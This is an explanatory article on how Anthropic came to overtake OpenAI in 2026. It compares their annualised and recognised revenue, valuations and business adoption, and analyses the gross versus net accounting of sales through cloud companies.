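# Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI in 2026

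## The claim of May 2026 and the two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build and sell access to large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text and computer code. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. From ChatGPT's release in late 2022 until early 2026, OpenAI had more users, more revenue and a higher valuation than Anthropic, and most investors and journalists considered it the industry leader. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI on some of these measures, and in May many newsletters, podcasts and newspapers said that Anthropic had overtaken it.

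People who said in May 2026 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI meant different things. Some meant annualised revenue, which scales a company's recent sales up to a full year (one month's revenue times twelve, for example), and so is not money actually earned over a year. Others meant the value investors put on each company, or the share of American businesses that paid for its products. Anthropic took the lead on these measures at different dates. It was still far behind in number of users, probably the measure a layman would think of first.

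### What the commentators wrote

Podcasters used the strongest word of the month, "dethroned". On 28 May Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion from investors. A news podcast released that day was titled *Anthropic Dethrones OpenAI with $30B Raise* (2026), which still gave the smaller sum from earlier reports of the talks. *Anthropic just dethroned OpenAI with $965B valuation*, an episode of the weekday show AI in 10, used the same verb. Weekly newsletters mostly used "passes", "tops" or "pulls away".

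One of those newsletters, Sara in WonderTech, reported the overtaking repeatedly in May. The issue of 3 May was titled "Anthropic Is More Valuable Than OpenAI". An essay the next day asked how OpenAI had lost the revenue race, the issue of 17 May had an item on how Anthropic "finally passed OpenAI", and the 31 May issue reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in valuation. No Anthropic funding round had closed by 3 May at a valuation above OpenAI's, so the first headline must have rested on investors' offers or on the resale price of existing shares. GritAI's late-April newsletter *The week Anthropic overtook OpenAI* was based on resale prices. On the secondary market, where holders of shares in private companies sell them, buyers were paying prices that implied valuations of $1 trillion for Anthropic and $880 billion for OpenAI.

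The revenue claim was even older. Distill Intelligence's *AI Leaders Weekly Briefing* included it on 10 April, and in late April it was the biggest story of the week in Awesome Agents' *Anthropic tops OpenAI, $40B Google deal, and AI agents cause real damage*. On 5 May, *Anthropic Beats OpenAI + Google's $40B Bet* (2026), an episode of the weekly podcast AI News in 5, still presented it as new.

A second wave of reports began on 13 May, when Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, published figures showing that more of its customers paid Anthropic than paid OpenAI. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, announced the result in a newsletter, Econ Lab's *Anthropic beats OpenAI*. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) and a Wall Street Journal podcast episode, *How Anthropic Pulled Ahead of OpenAI to Lead the AI Boom* (2026), followed the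 same day. Kate Clark's article for the same newspaper called Anthropic "the presumptive front-runner", and Low (2026) reposted it two days later under a less careful title, *Anthropic Has Now Surpassed OpenAI In Valuation and Revenue Run Rate*. By 17 May, Alex Banks' *Anthropic Pulls Away, OpenAI Strikes Back, and Google's Gemini Rising* described the lead as widening "on every front all at once". Awesome Agents' *Verdict, IPO, and Anthropic Takes the Lead* followed around 19 May.

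The funding round of 28 May set off the last and biggest wave of headlines. Mark Tauschek and Bill Wong of the advisory firm Info-Tech wrote that Anthropic had "dominated the news again this week" (Tauschek and Wong (2026), in *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*). The Financial Express newspaper's roundup, *AI affordability wakeup call, Anthropic's $65bn mega round*, listed the overtaking first. *Anthropic Tops OpenAI, Starbucks Miscounts Inventory, and ECB Warns of AI Risks* (2026), a Best Practice AI brief of 31 May, gave the valuation as $900 billion in the summary of one news item and $965 billion in the next, because the first figure excluded the new cash and the second included it.

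### The issue of 6 May

AI Weekly Wrap-Up's *Anthropic pulls ahead*, from 6 May, makes the fullest case for the claim. It says that in two months Anthropic had surged ahead "in every important dimension", and gives five reasons: revenue, valuation, the success of Anthropic's programming tool, public goodwill and an investment by Google.

For revenue the author set $44 billion for Anthropic against $25 billion for OpenAI. Both are annualised figures, though the author also called them annual revenue, which neither company had come near earning in a year. The $44 billion was an outside estimate, too; the last milestone Anthropic had reached, in April, was $30 billion. (The author also dates Anthropic's $10 billion to January 2025, an obvious slip for January 2026.)

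The valuation claim was three weeks early. Anthropic was "raising money" at $900 billion, against OpenAI's $850 billion, but negotiations were still under way. A week later Clark was still writing about offers, and noted that a deal at that price would more than double Anthropic's existing valuation. It is also a little unclear which title the claim referred to. According to the newsletter itself, OpenAI had already lost the title of most valuable private company to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's AI business, xAI, so Anthropic could become the most valuable AI start-up only if SpaceX was not counted as one.

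The author gave no comparable OpenAI figure for the other three claims. The first described Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, as becoming the standard in large companies, while users were arguing over whether OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, had caught up. The author also thought Anthropic had won goodwill by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Finally, Google, a competitor, was investing $40 billion in Anthropic, which the author read as a sign that Google feared losing. GritAI reported the investment as "up to" $40 billion, at a valuation of $350 billion, and Awesome Agents reported that Google was also committing five gigawatts of computing capacity. Google sells Anthropic computing power, so it had reasons to invest other than fear.

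The five claims leave out the number of users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, by OpenAI's count. The author knew this and argued that OpenAI had been "chasing rainbows" in trying to become a consumer product like Facebook, while the money was in large businesses. That may turn out to be right, but then "every important dimension" means only the dimensions on which Anthropic was ahead.

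### OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Musk promised a billion dollars and gave $38 million, according to AI Weekly Wrap-Up. He later sued, alleging that OpenAI had broken its non-profit charter. A jury in Oakland rejected all his claims in May 2026 because he had brought them too late. By then OpenAI had long been a very large business. The turning point came in late 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public and began to attract users and capital faster than any AI company before it.

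Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both vice-presidents at OpenAI, left with several colleagues after clashing with Altman and founded Anthropic in 2021. Contrary Research, a firm that profiles private companies, traces the break to tension over ethics and safety. Anthropic has made safety research part of its public image ever since. Its early contributions included "constitutional AI", a way of training a model to follow a written set of principles.

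Anthropic could have released Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had an early version in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it after employees objected that doing so might start a dangerous race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and the race started anyway. *Anthropic*, Singh's magazine profile from November 2026, makes this irony the centre of the company's story.

Anthropic also found it harder to raise money. Dario Amodei had sought early funding from wealthy donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. This tied the company to people such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, and many mainstream investors stayed away. According to Clark, the shortage forced the company to be disciplined, and it concentrated on tools for businesses. She cites Divesh Makan, founder of the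 investment firm Iconiq and an investor in Anthropic, who recalled the founders having to ask "how do I do more with less?" An investor has some interest in a flattering account, but it is not disputed that Anthropic built its business around companies, while OpenAI focused on the general public.

### How they earn money

Both companies sell subscriptions. A person or employer pays a flat monthly price for ChatGPT or Claude, and the company's income grows with the number of subscribers, largely regardless of how much each one uses the product.

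Under usage billing, the customer pays by the token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The customer is usually a business that connects its own software to the model or gives its programmers a tool that does so. The seller charges for the tokens that go into the model and, at a higher rate, for those that come out. In May 2026 the Awesome Agents newsletter listed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens in and $5 per million out, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8. Neither was its company's best model at the time.

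At those prices a single question to a chatbot costs a fraction of a cent. An agent, which is a model that works through a task by itself, costs more because it takes many steps, such as reading files, running programs and checking its own results, and every step uses tokens. Best Practice AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the typical agent job uses 96,000 tokens before the answer begins. On Claude Haiku that would cost between 10 and 48 cents, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. A programmer who started a hundred such jobs a day would spend between $10 and $48, or a good deal more with a more expensive model.

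A customer billed by usage can therefore multiply its spending without signing a new contract, and some did so by accident. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to the Financial Express. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) compares tokens with mobile data, which phone companies also sold in units that left customers with little idea of what they were getting for their money. After several rounds of shocking bills, the phone companies switched to capped flat-rate bundles. Evans says that nobody has yet settled how to price AI products, but he does not claim that AI companies will make the same switch.

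Customers buy a good part of this usage through a third party. A business that already rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Claude to the same bill, and the cloud company keeps a share. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude was the first leading model on sale from all three, according to The Straits Times' *Claude maker Anthropic tops OpenAI as world's most valuable AI start-up*. OpenAI was catching up, as Amazon had widened access to OpenAI's models on its cloud service in late April. Anthropic and OpenAI count these sales differently in their revenue figures, which complicates any comparison of the two.

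OpenAI could also earn money from the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. Sara in WonderTech noted that it was signing up advertisers by 10 May. Anthropic's strength was in customers who spent heavily. Banks reported that more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, up from about a dozen two years before, and that their number had doubled in under two months.

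In May both companies also moved into a form of consulting, placing engineers inside other firms to get the models working there. Anthropic announced a $1.5 billion venture on 4 May with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. OpenAI followed on 11 May with a company that had $4 billion from 19 backers.

### Earlier changes of leader

The lead in AI had already changed hands within the previous year. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (30 April), OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025. Google then became the company to beat, as its Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's and took some of OpenAI's consumer business. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had replaced Google after its coding tool caught on. Stratechery's weekly digest *Myth and Mythos* similarly described a new winner every few months, with Anthropic only the latest.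 Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) had described Anthropic as the company to chase in February, but it opened with how fleeting supremacy in AI can be.

On this account, Anthropic took the lead from Google in the spring, and Google had taken it from OpenAI some months before. One reason to expect such turnover is that language models, as Evans points out, have no network effect. A telephone or an operating system becomes more useful as more people adopt it, but a model does not, so a large customer base does little to keep customers from leaving. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, put the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at close to nothing and added that Codex did the same tasks for less. Kharazian remained pessimistic about Anthropic's prospects even on the day of announcing its lead. Several corporate buyers told Axios that their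 technology departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could change supplier.

The earlier changes in the lead, though, were mostly about which company had the best model and which was in the news. Google took the lead because of the quality of its models and its gains among consumers. In May, Anthropic's admirers pointed to sales, and that spring's reports that it had overtaken OpenAI included dates and numbers.

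| Date (2026) | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Weekly app downloads in the US | Ahead for the first time, briefly | Behind | Low |
| By 10 April | Annualised revenue | Over $30 billion | $24 billion (late March) | Distill Intelligence; Low |
| Late April | Value implied by resale of shares | $1 trillion | $880 billion | GritAI |
| 13 May (for April) | Share of businesses on Ramp that paid for its products | 34.4% | 32.3% | Econ Lab |
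| 28 May | Valuation at latest funding round | $965 billion | $852 billion (March) | The Straits Times |

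## Annualised revenue and the date the order changed

The revenue claims of April and May 2026 were based on annualised revenue, also called the run rate. Accounting rules do not define it, so each company chooses how to calculate it.

### How the two companies calculate it

Instead of simply multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, Anthropic uses a formula that it set out in the prospectus for its sale of shares in November. As Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains, it treats its two kinds of income separately:

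run rate = 13 × (usage fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. A 28-day window also always contains four weekends, which makes it a steadier measure than a calendar month for a product that people use mostly at work.

The formula gave about $81 billion for 31 October 2026. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. If the share was the same in October, the $81 billion was extrapolated from a little over $6 billion of actual sales, made up of roughly $4.9 billion of usage in four weeks and $1.4 billion of subscriptions in a month.

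The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the same formula at the end of May, from a Reuters column that relied on an unnamed source. Anthropic therefore seems to have used one method throughout the relevant period.

OpenAI has not published its formula for annualised revenue. The closest description is in a Wall Street Journal report from early December, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. According to the report, OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. That sounds much like Anthropic's method. The main known difference is that Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies at the full price and OpenAI does not.

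Multiplying a short period's revenue by twelve or thirteen also multiplies anything unusual in it. Willison repeats an anonymous story from Axios about a company that forgot to limit its employees' use of Claude and spent half a billion dollars in one month. That mistake would have added $6 billion to Anthropic's annualised revenue.

Anthropic itself warns in the prospectus that the figure can swing with holidays and can include charges to customers it later finds to have broken its usage policies. No outsider has verified the internal data behind the figure, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) points out. Customers could also cut most of this spending at short notice, because usage fees brought in 83% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026).

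### Why it runs ahead of revenue earned

At the end of 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion. The Financial Express reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025, the sales that accounting rules let it record for that year, was $4.59 billion. The annualised figure is higher because it extends December's pace of sales over a full year, and in January Anthropic was selling at little more than a ninth of that pace.

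One can estimate the smaller number from Anthropic's milestones in annualised revenue. Its annualised revenue was nearly $1 billion in December 2024, $2 billion at the end of March 2025 and $3 billion about two months later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI*. It passed $5 billion in August and was approaching $7 billion in October, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). Annualised revenue therefore averaged about $1.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, and a quarter of that is $375 million. Anthropic recorded revenue of $376 million for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. The same method gives about $4.2 billion for the full year, a little under the true figure, partly because some of the milestones were stated as "more than".

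There is a general rule behind this. Suppose that annualised revenue grows at a steady percentage rate, multiplies by *k* over a year and ends the year at *R*. Then

revenue earned in the year = *R* × (1 − 1/*k*) / ln *k*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A company that does not grow (*k* close to 1) earns all of *R*. One that doubles earns 72% of it, and one that grows ninefold, as Anthropic did in 2025, earns only 40%. Anthropic in fact earned 51%, because it grew faster early in the year than late.

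OpenAI has the same gap between annualised and earned revenue, but a smaller one. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said its annualised revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). The rule gives $11.6 billion for revenue earned that year, and OpenAI had projected a little more than $12 billion. Comparing two companies by annualised rather than earned revenue therefore favours the one growing faster, which in the spring of 2026 was Anthropic by a wide margin.

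### The two series

Anthropic usually announced its annualised revenue when it raised money or signed a large contract. It reported $14 billion on 12 February and more than $30 billion on 6 April. Between those dates, Bloomberg reported that the figure had passed $19 billion, and Small (2026) repeated this on 5 March in *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion*.

An investment memo by Galileo Research (2026) attributes the $44 billion estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue that circulated at the beginning of May to SemiAnalysis. The estimate was good, since Anthropic (2026) said when it announced its funding round on 28 May that it had crossed $47 billion earlier that month. Even its investors had expected less, because figures they had seen put the company on track for $50 billion only at the end of June, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted.

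The same article mentions 80-fold growth in the first quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from $9 billion to $30 billion. Someone probably annualised the growth as well. A company that triples every quarter for a year grows by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 times.

By the end of July Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. In September the New York Times put it above $100 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic's annualised revenue tops $100 billion ahead of possible November IPO*. The prospectus figures imply about $71 billion for 30 September, so the New York Times figure was either wrong or a count of something else.

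OpenAI's revenue series has fewer data points. In its 31 March post announcing that it had raised $122 billion, OpenAI (2026) wrote "We are now generating $2B in revenue per month", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). The $24 billion in the April and May comparisons is that monthly figure multiplied by twelve. A spokesman later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not meant the monthly figure as a precise run rate.

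In late September, several news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. That figure was wrong, or at least not comparable with OpenAI's earlier one, because it came from an attempt to count OpenAI's sales in Anthropic's way. On 8 October the Financial Times reported from documents shared with investors that the number was close to $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) also gives almost $50 billion for September. By OpenAI's own method, its annualised revenue had therefore roughly doubled in six months.

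| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Over $20 billion | Willison; Fortune |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | | Willison |
| Early March | Over $19 billion | | Small |
| 31 March | | $24 billion ($2 billion a month) | Constellation Research |
| 6 April | Over $30 billion | | Willison |
| Early May | $44 billion (outside estimate) | | Galileo Research |
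| May | Over $47 billion | | Anthropic |
| End of July | Over $65 billion | | CNA |
| 30 September | About $71 billion | Almost $50 billion | Ehsan; Business Standard |
| 31 October | About $81 billion | | Ehsan |
| 30 November | | $50 billion | Hindustan Times |

### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

Neither company published a figure for the day on which the lines crossed, but the date is easy to estimate. From 31 December to 6 April is 96 days, and in that time Anthropic went from $9 billion to $30 billion. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it reached OpenAI's $24 billion after

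96 × ln(24/9) / ln(30/9) ≈ 78 days

which is 19 March. OpenAI was growing too, from about $20 billion at the start of the year, so its own figure in mid-March was a bit under $24 billion. Allowing for that moves the crossing forward by two days, to 17 March.

Growth was not really constant. The Irish Times reports that Henry Blodget, an analyst who became known during the dotcom bubble, calculated that Anthropic's revenue rose by 88% in February. A steady climb from $9 billion to $30 billion needs only about 46% a month. Constant growth would have put Anthropic at $15.4 billion on 12 February and $20.1 billion on 5 March. The reported figures were $14 billion and just over $19 billion, so the company was slightly behind that pace and caught up later in March. Starting the calculation from $19 billion on 5 March gives an estimate of 21 March for the date Anthropic overtook OpenAI. All three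 estimates fall in the second half of March.

OpenAI's $24 billion is the uncertain figure, given the spokesman's remark, but it cannot be far off. Press reports put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month, which is consistent with $2 billion in March. Even a fairly large error would not move the date much. In early March, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $19 billion, still below OpenAI's at the start of the year. On 6 April it was above $30 billion, while OpenAI's revenue for the whole second quarter was equivalent to only $27 billion a year. Anthropic must have overtaken OpenAI between those two dates, at least by each company's own way of counting. If both had counted sales through cloud companies the same way, the date would be later.

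The newsletters that reported the change around 10 April were therefore about three weeks late, and those that presented it as new in May were at least six weeks late.

### Revenue by quarter

Recognised revenue gives a different date, with Anthropic moving ahead in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's prospectus lists $4.73 billion for the first quarter and about $11.6 billion for the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic moves toward historic IPO as revenue reaches $16.3B*, and nearly $17 billion for the third. OpenAI has published no accounts, but the news site The Information reported $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion for the same three quarters, according to Asianet Newsable. These figures are less reliable than Anthropic's, but the gaps are wide enough to leave little doubt about the order.

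OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was still about $1 billion higher than Anthropic's, although Anthropic had passed OpenAI on annualised revenue before the quarter ended. OpenAI took in close to $2 billion a month throughout the quarter, while Anthropic started January at about $750 million a month and reached OpenAI's level only in the last weeks of March.

When the May newsletters came out, OpenAI had earned more than Anthropic in both the latest completed quarter and the latest twelve months. Anthropic's revenue from April 2025 to March 2026 was about $9 billion, while OpenAI had projected more than $12 billion for 2025 and was still growing. Readers who took "revenue" in those headlines to mean a year's actual sales would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had sold more.

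Anthropic's quarterly revenue first exceeded OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, when it was almost $5 billion higher. Its total for the year probably caught up with OpenAI's some time in May. By the end of September, Anthropic had earned $33.24 billion in 2026, nearly $11 billion more than OpenAI.

The quarterly accounts can also be used to check Anthropic's earlier statements. Willison names the writer Ed Zitron as extremely sceptical of the $30 billion figure. Against such doubts, Willison argued that misleading investors about the figure would be securities fraud, and that the prospectus would reveal the truth anyway. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the average annual pace during that quarter, which should be close to the run rate the company stated around the middle of it.

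| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue (reported) | Anthropic's revenue × 4 | Run rate reported for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $5.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (12 February) |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.7 billion | $46.2 billion | Over $47 billion (May) |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $10 billion | $67.8 billion | Over $65 billion (end of July) |

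The second-quarter figures nearly match, at $46.2 billion and $47 billion. The third-quarter figure of $67.8 billion also fits, as it lies between July's $65 billion and September's $71 billion.

In the first quarter the stated figure was well below the average pace, the opposite of what a sceptic would expect. Much of the reason is that the formula uses the previous 28 days of sales, so it reflects the pace about two weeks earlier. That lag makes no difference at most companies, but Anthropic was growing by about 1.25% a day that quarter, or 19% in two weeks. Its actual daily sales may therefore have overtaken OpenAI's a week or two before the annualised figures crossed.

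### OpenAI's missed target

Growth at Anthropic slowed over the summer. Singh notes from the prospectus that recognised revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Blodget calculates that the monthly increase was down to 4% in September. Anthropic mentions seasonal effects in the filing, though The Irish Times observes that seasonality is more common in mature businesses than in one growing this fast.

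OpenAI's growth meanwhile sped up. Its reported revenue rose by 49% in the third quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's. Sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September, and in October it told investors that it expected annualised revenue to rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year. For a few weeks it was reasonable to think that OpenAI might close the gap.

OpenAI's growth then stopped, with the Wall Street Journal reporting at the beginning of December that the company had ended November at $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier. One of the newspaper's sources said this was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have reached about $63 billion by the end of November,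 so the internal outlook and what investors had heard in October seem to have been the same plan.

The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed the shortfall largely on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2, the model that followed GPT-6. They said neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected. Investors still took the report seriously, and shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main backers, fell by as much as 10% the next day, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

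OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion in its reply. A spokesperson said that the annualised revenue of its business division had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was growing rapidly, that cybersecurity offered new opportunities, and that the technology's economic potential was still largely untapped. The doubling happened before the stall, and Friar had already cited strong business growth in a November interview when giving the end-of-September total as close to $50 billion. Advertising in ChatGPT is more relevant to the current quarter. It recently reached $3 billion annualised, up from nothing at the start of the year, but is still only 6% of the total.

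Anthropic's latest annualised revenue figure is $81 billion for 31 October, about 14% more than a month before. If OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat throughout October, as the Wall Street Journal's account suggests, Anthropic's lead grew from about $21 billion to about $31 billion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth will slow, possibly sharply. Reuters' sources had expected its annualised revenue to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, which would require 11% growth in both November and December.

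## How sales through cloud companies are counted

OpenAI's main objection to the revenue comparison is that Anthropic's figure includes money Anthropic never keeps. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, which accountants call gross reporting. When a customer buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI records only its share of the price, which is called net reporting. The same customer spending therefore adds more to Anthropic's revenue than to OpenAI's.

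### A sale of $100

When a business buys Claude through its Amazon account, Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the fee as an expense under "sales, marketing, and partnerships". In 2025 the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would receive $84 from a $100 sale but record $100 in revenue.

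Now suppose the business spends its $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which dates from when Anthropic's annualised revenue was $19 billion, reports that OpenAI gets 20% of the price. On those terms, OpenAI records only $20 of the $100 as revenue.

| | Claude through a cloud company (2025 average) | OpenAI's models through Azure |
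|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Cloud company keeps | $16 | $80 |
| AI company receives | $84 | $20 |
| AI company records as revenue | $100 | $20 |
| AI company records as a partner's fee | $16 | Nothing |

The choice affects any headline about which company sells more, but it doesn't affect profit. If Anthropic reported net, it would record $84 of revenue and no fee, leaving the same $84 for computers and salaries.

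OpenAI also reports some revenue gross. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under a separate part of their agreement, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI reports its revenue before subtracting that payment. If someone buys a $20 subscription directly from OpenAI, the company records $20 and owes Microsoft $4.

### Principal or agent

American companies follow a revenue standard called ASC 606. When more than one company takes part in a sale, the one that controls the product before the customer gets it is the principal, and it records the full price as revenue. A company that arranges for someone else to supply the customer is an agent, and records only its commission. A supermarket that buys milk and resells it is a principal, while a website that books rooms for hotels is usually an agent.

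Control is not always obvious, so the standard lists three signs of it. The principal is normally the party that is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer ordered, bears the risk of unsold stock, and can set the price.

Anthropic relies on the first and the last of these. According to a draft of the prospectus reported by Reuters, it sets the prices and delivers the service. It also has its own contracts with the customers. But the cloud companies handle much of the money. They were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider of its models on Azure, so it leaves Microsoft's share of the price out of its own revenue.

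In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions under the test. She said the result depends on their contracts and on the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. Anthropic and OpenAI may well both be following the rules, but that does not make their totals comparable.

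### OpenAI's $8 billion

In April, OpenAI's new revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic overstated its annualised revenue by about $8 billion, according to Gizmodo. The memo soon leaked, and Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) covered it on 13 April. Dresser's figure would reduce the $30 billion Anthropic had just announced to $22 billion, below OpenAI's $24 billion. She complained in part that Anthropic was "grossing up" its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google.

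Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* said such figures are easy to attack because private companies disclose so little about how they calculate them. Dresser's criticism is open to challenge too, since she had no access to Anthropic's accounts. The memo also called demand from OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon "frankly staggering" and said OpenAI was working hard to turn the partnership into a large sales channel. OpenAI would have to apply the principal-or-agent test to those sales too.

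OpenAI told investors much the same as it had told its staff. In June, Reuters reported OpenAI's claim that Anthropic's method inflated revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting practice and recorded gross revenue because it was the "principal" in the transaction. Anthropic gave no figure of its own, but in September a person familiar with its finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by only 6% to 10%.

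### What the prospectus showed

Anthropic was still reporting these sales gross when it filed its prospectus on 26 October. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* had predicted in June that the SEC would look closely at this choice. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, so its publication is not a ruling in Anthropic's favour.

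The prospectus made it possible to check the size of the effect. Sales through cloud companies made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47%, or about $2.16 billion, in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the share was 48%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, or about $7.8 billion.

The fees grew much faster than the sales. In 2025 Anthropic paid the cloud companies roughly $351 million, or 7.6% of its revenue, well within the range the person gave Axios. In the first half of 2026 its fees to "channel partners", a group that includes the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. The year-earlier fees were at most $120 million, because that was Anthropic's entire expense for sales, marketing and partnerships in that period. Fees in the first half of 2026 were therefore between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion,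 or about 17% of revenue.

If all of that went to the cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of every dollar of sales they made, more than twice the 2025 rate. Some of it may have gone to other partners, so their share could be lower. Either way, 6% to 10% was too low for 2026, and OpenAI was right that the difference was billions of dollars.

Dresser's $8 billion was still too high. It is 27% of $30 billion, and 27% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 is $4.3 billion. Anthropic spent only $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in those six months, including advertising and its own sales staff. The calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* give the same limit. Anthropic had 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing,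 so the fees took at most about 19 cents.

If the overstatement was 17%, it came to about $5 billion in early April. Anthropic's annualised revenue would then have been about $25 billion on a net basis, just ahead of OpenAI's $24 billion.

Dresser's comparison was also inconsistent, because she subtracted Anthropic's payments to its partners but not OpenAI's payment to Microsoft. An accountant could justify this, since Microsoft has no part in selling ChatGPT subscriptions and its 20% is not a reseller's fee. But if the objection is to counting money owed to a partner, it applies to OpenAI too. Subtracting Microsoft's 20% reduces OpenAI's $24 billion to about $19 billion, less than Dresser's $22 billion figure for Anthropic.

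### The break-even

One can also work out how large the fees would have to be to erase Anthropic's lead. Let *A* and *O* be the revenues that Anthropic and OpenAI report, *s* the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud companies, and *c* the part of each such sale that the cloud company keeps. Net reporting would reduce Anthropic's revenue to *A* × (1 − *s* × *c*). This equals OpenAI's revenue when

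*s* × *c* = 1 − *O*/*A*

The left-hand side is the cloud companies' fees as a share of Anthropic's total revenue. This share was 7.6% in 2025 and about 17% in the first half of 2026. For the second and third quarters, the calculation uses Anthropic's revenue from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and OpenAI's revenue from the press reports. The last column of the table assumes that cloud companies accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue throughout.

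| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Fees that would erase the lead (share of Anthropic's revenue) | Cut of each cloud sale this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April, annualised | $30 billion | $24 billion | 20% | 42% |
| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | $6.7 billion | 42% | 88% |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | $10 billion | 41% | 85% |
| 30 September, annualised | $71 billion | $50 billion | 30% | 62% |

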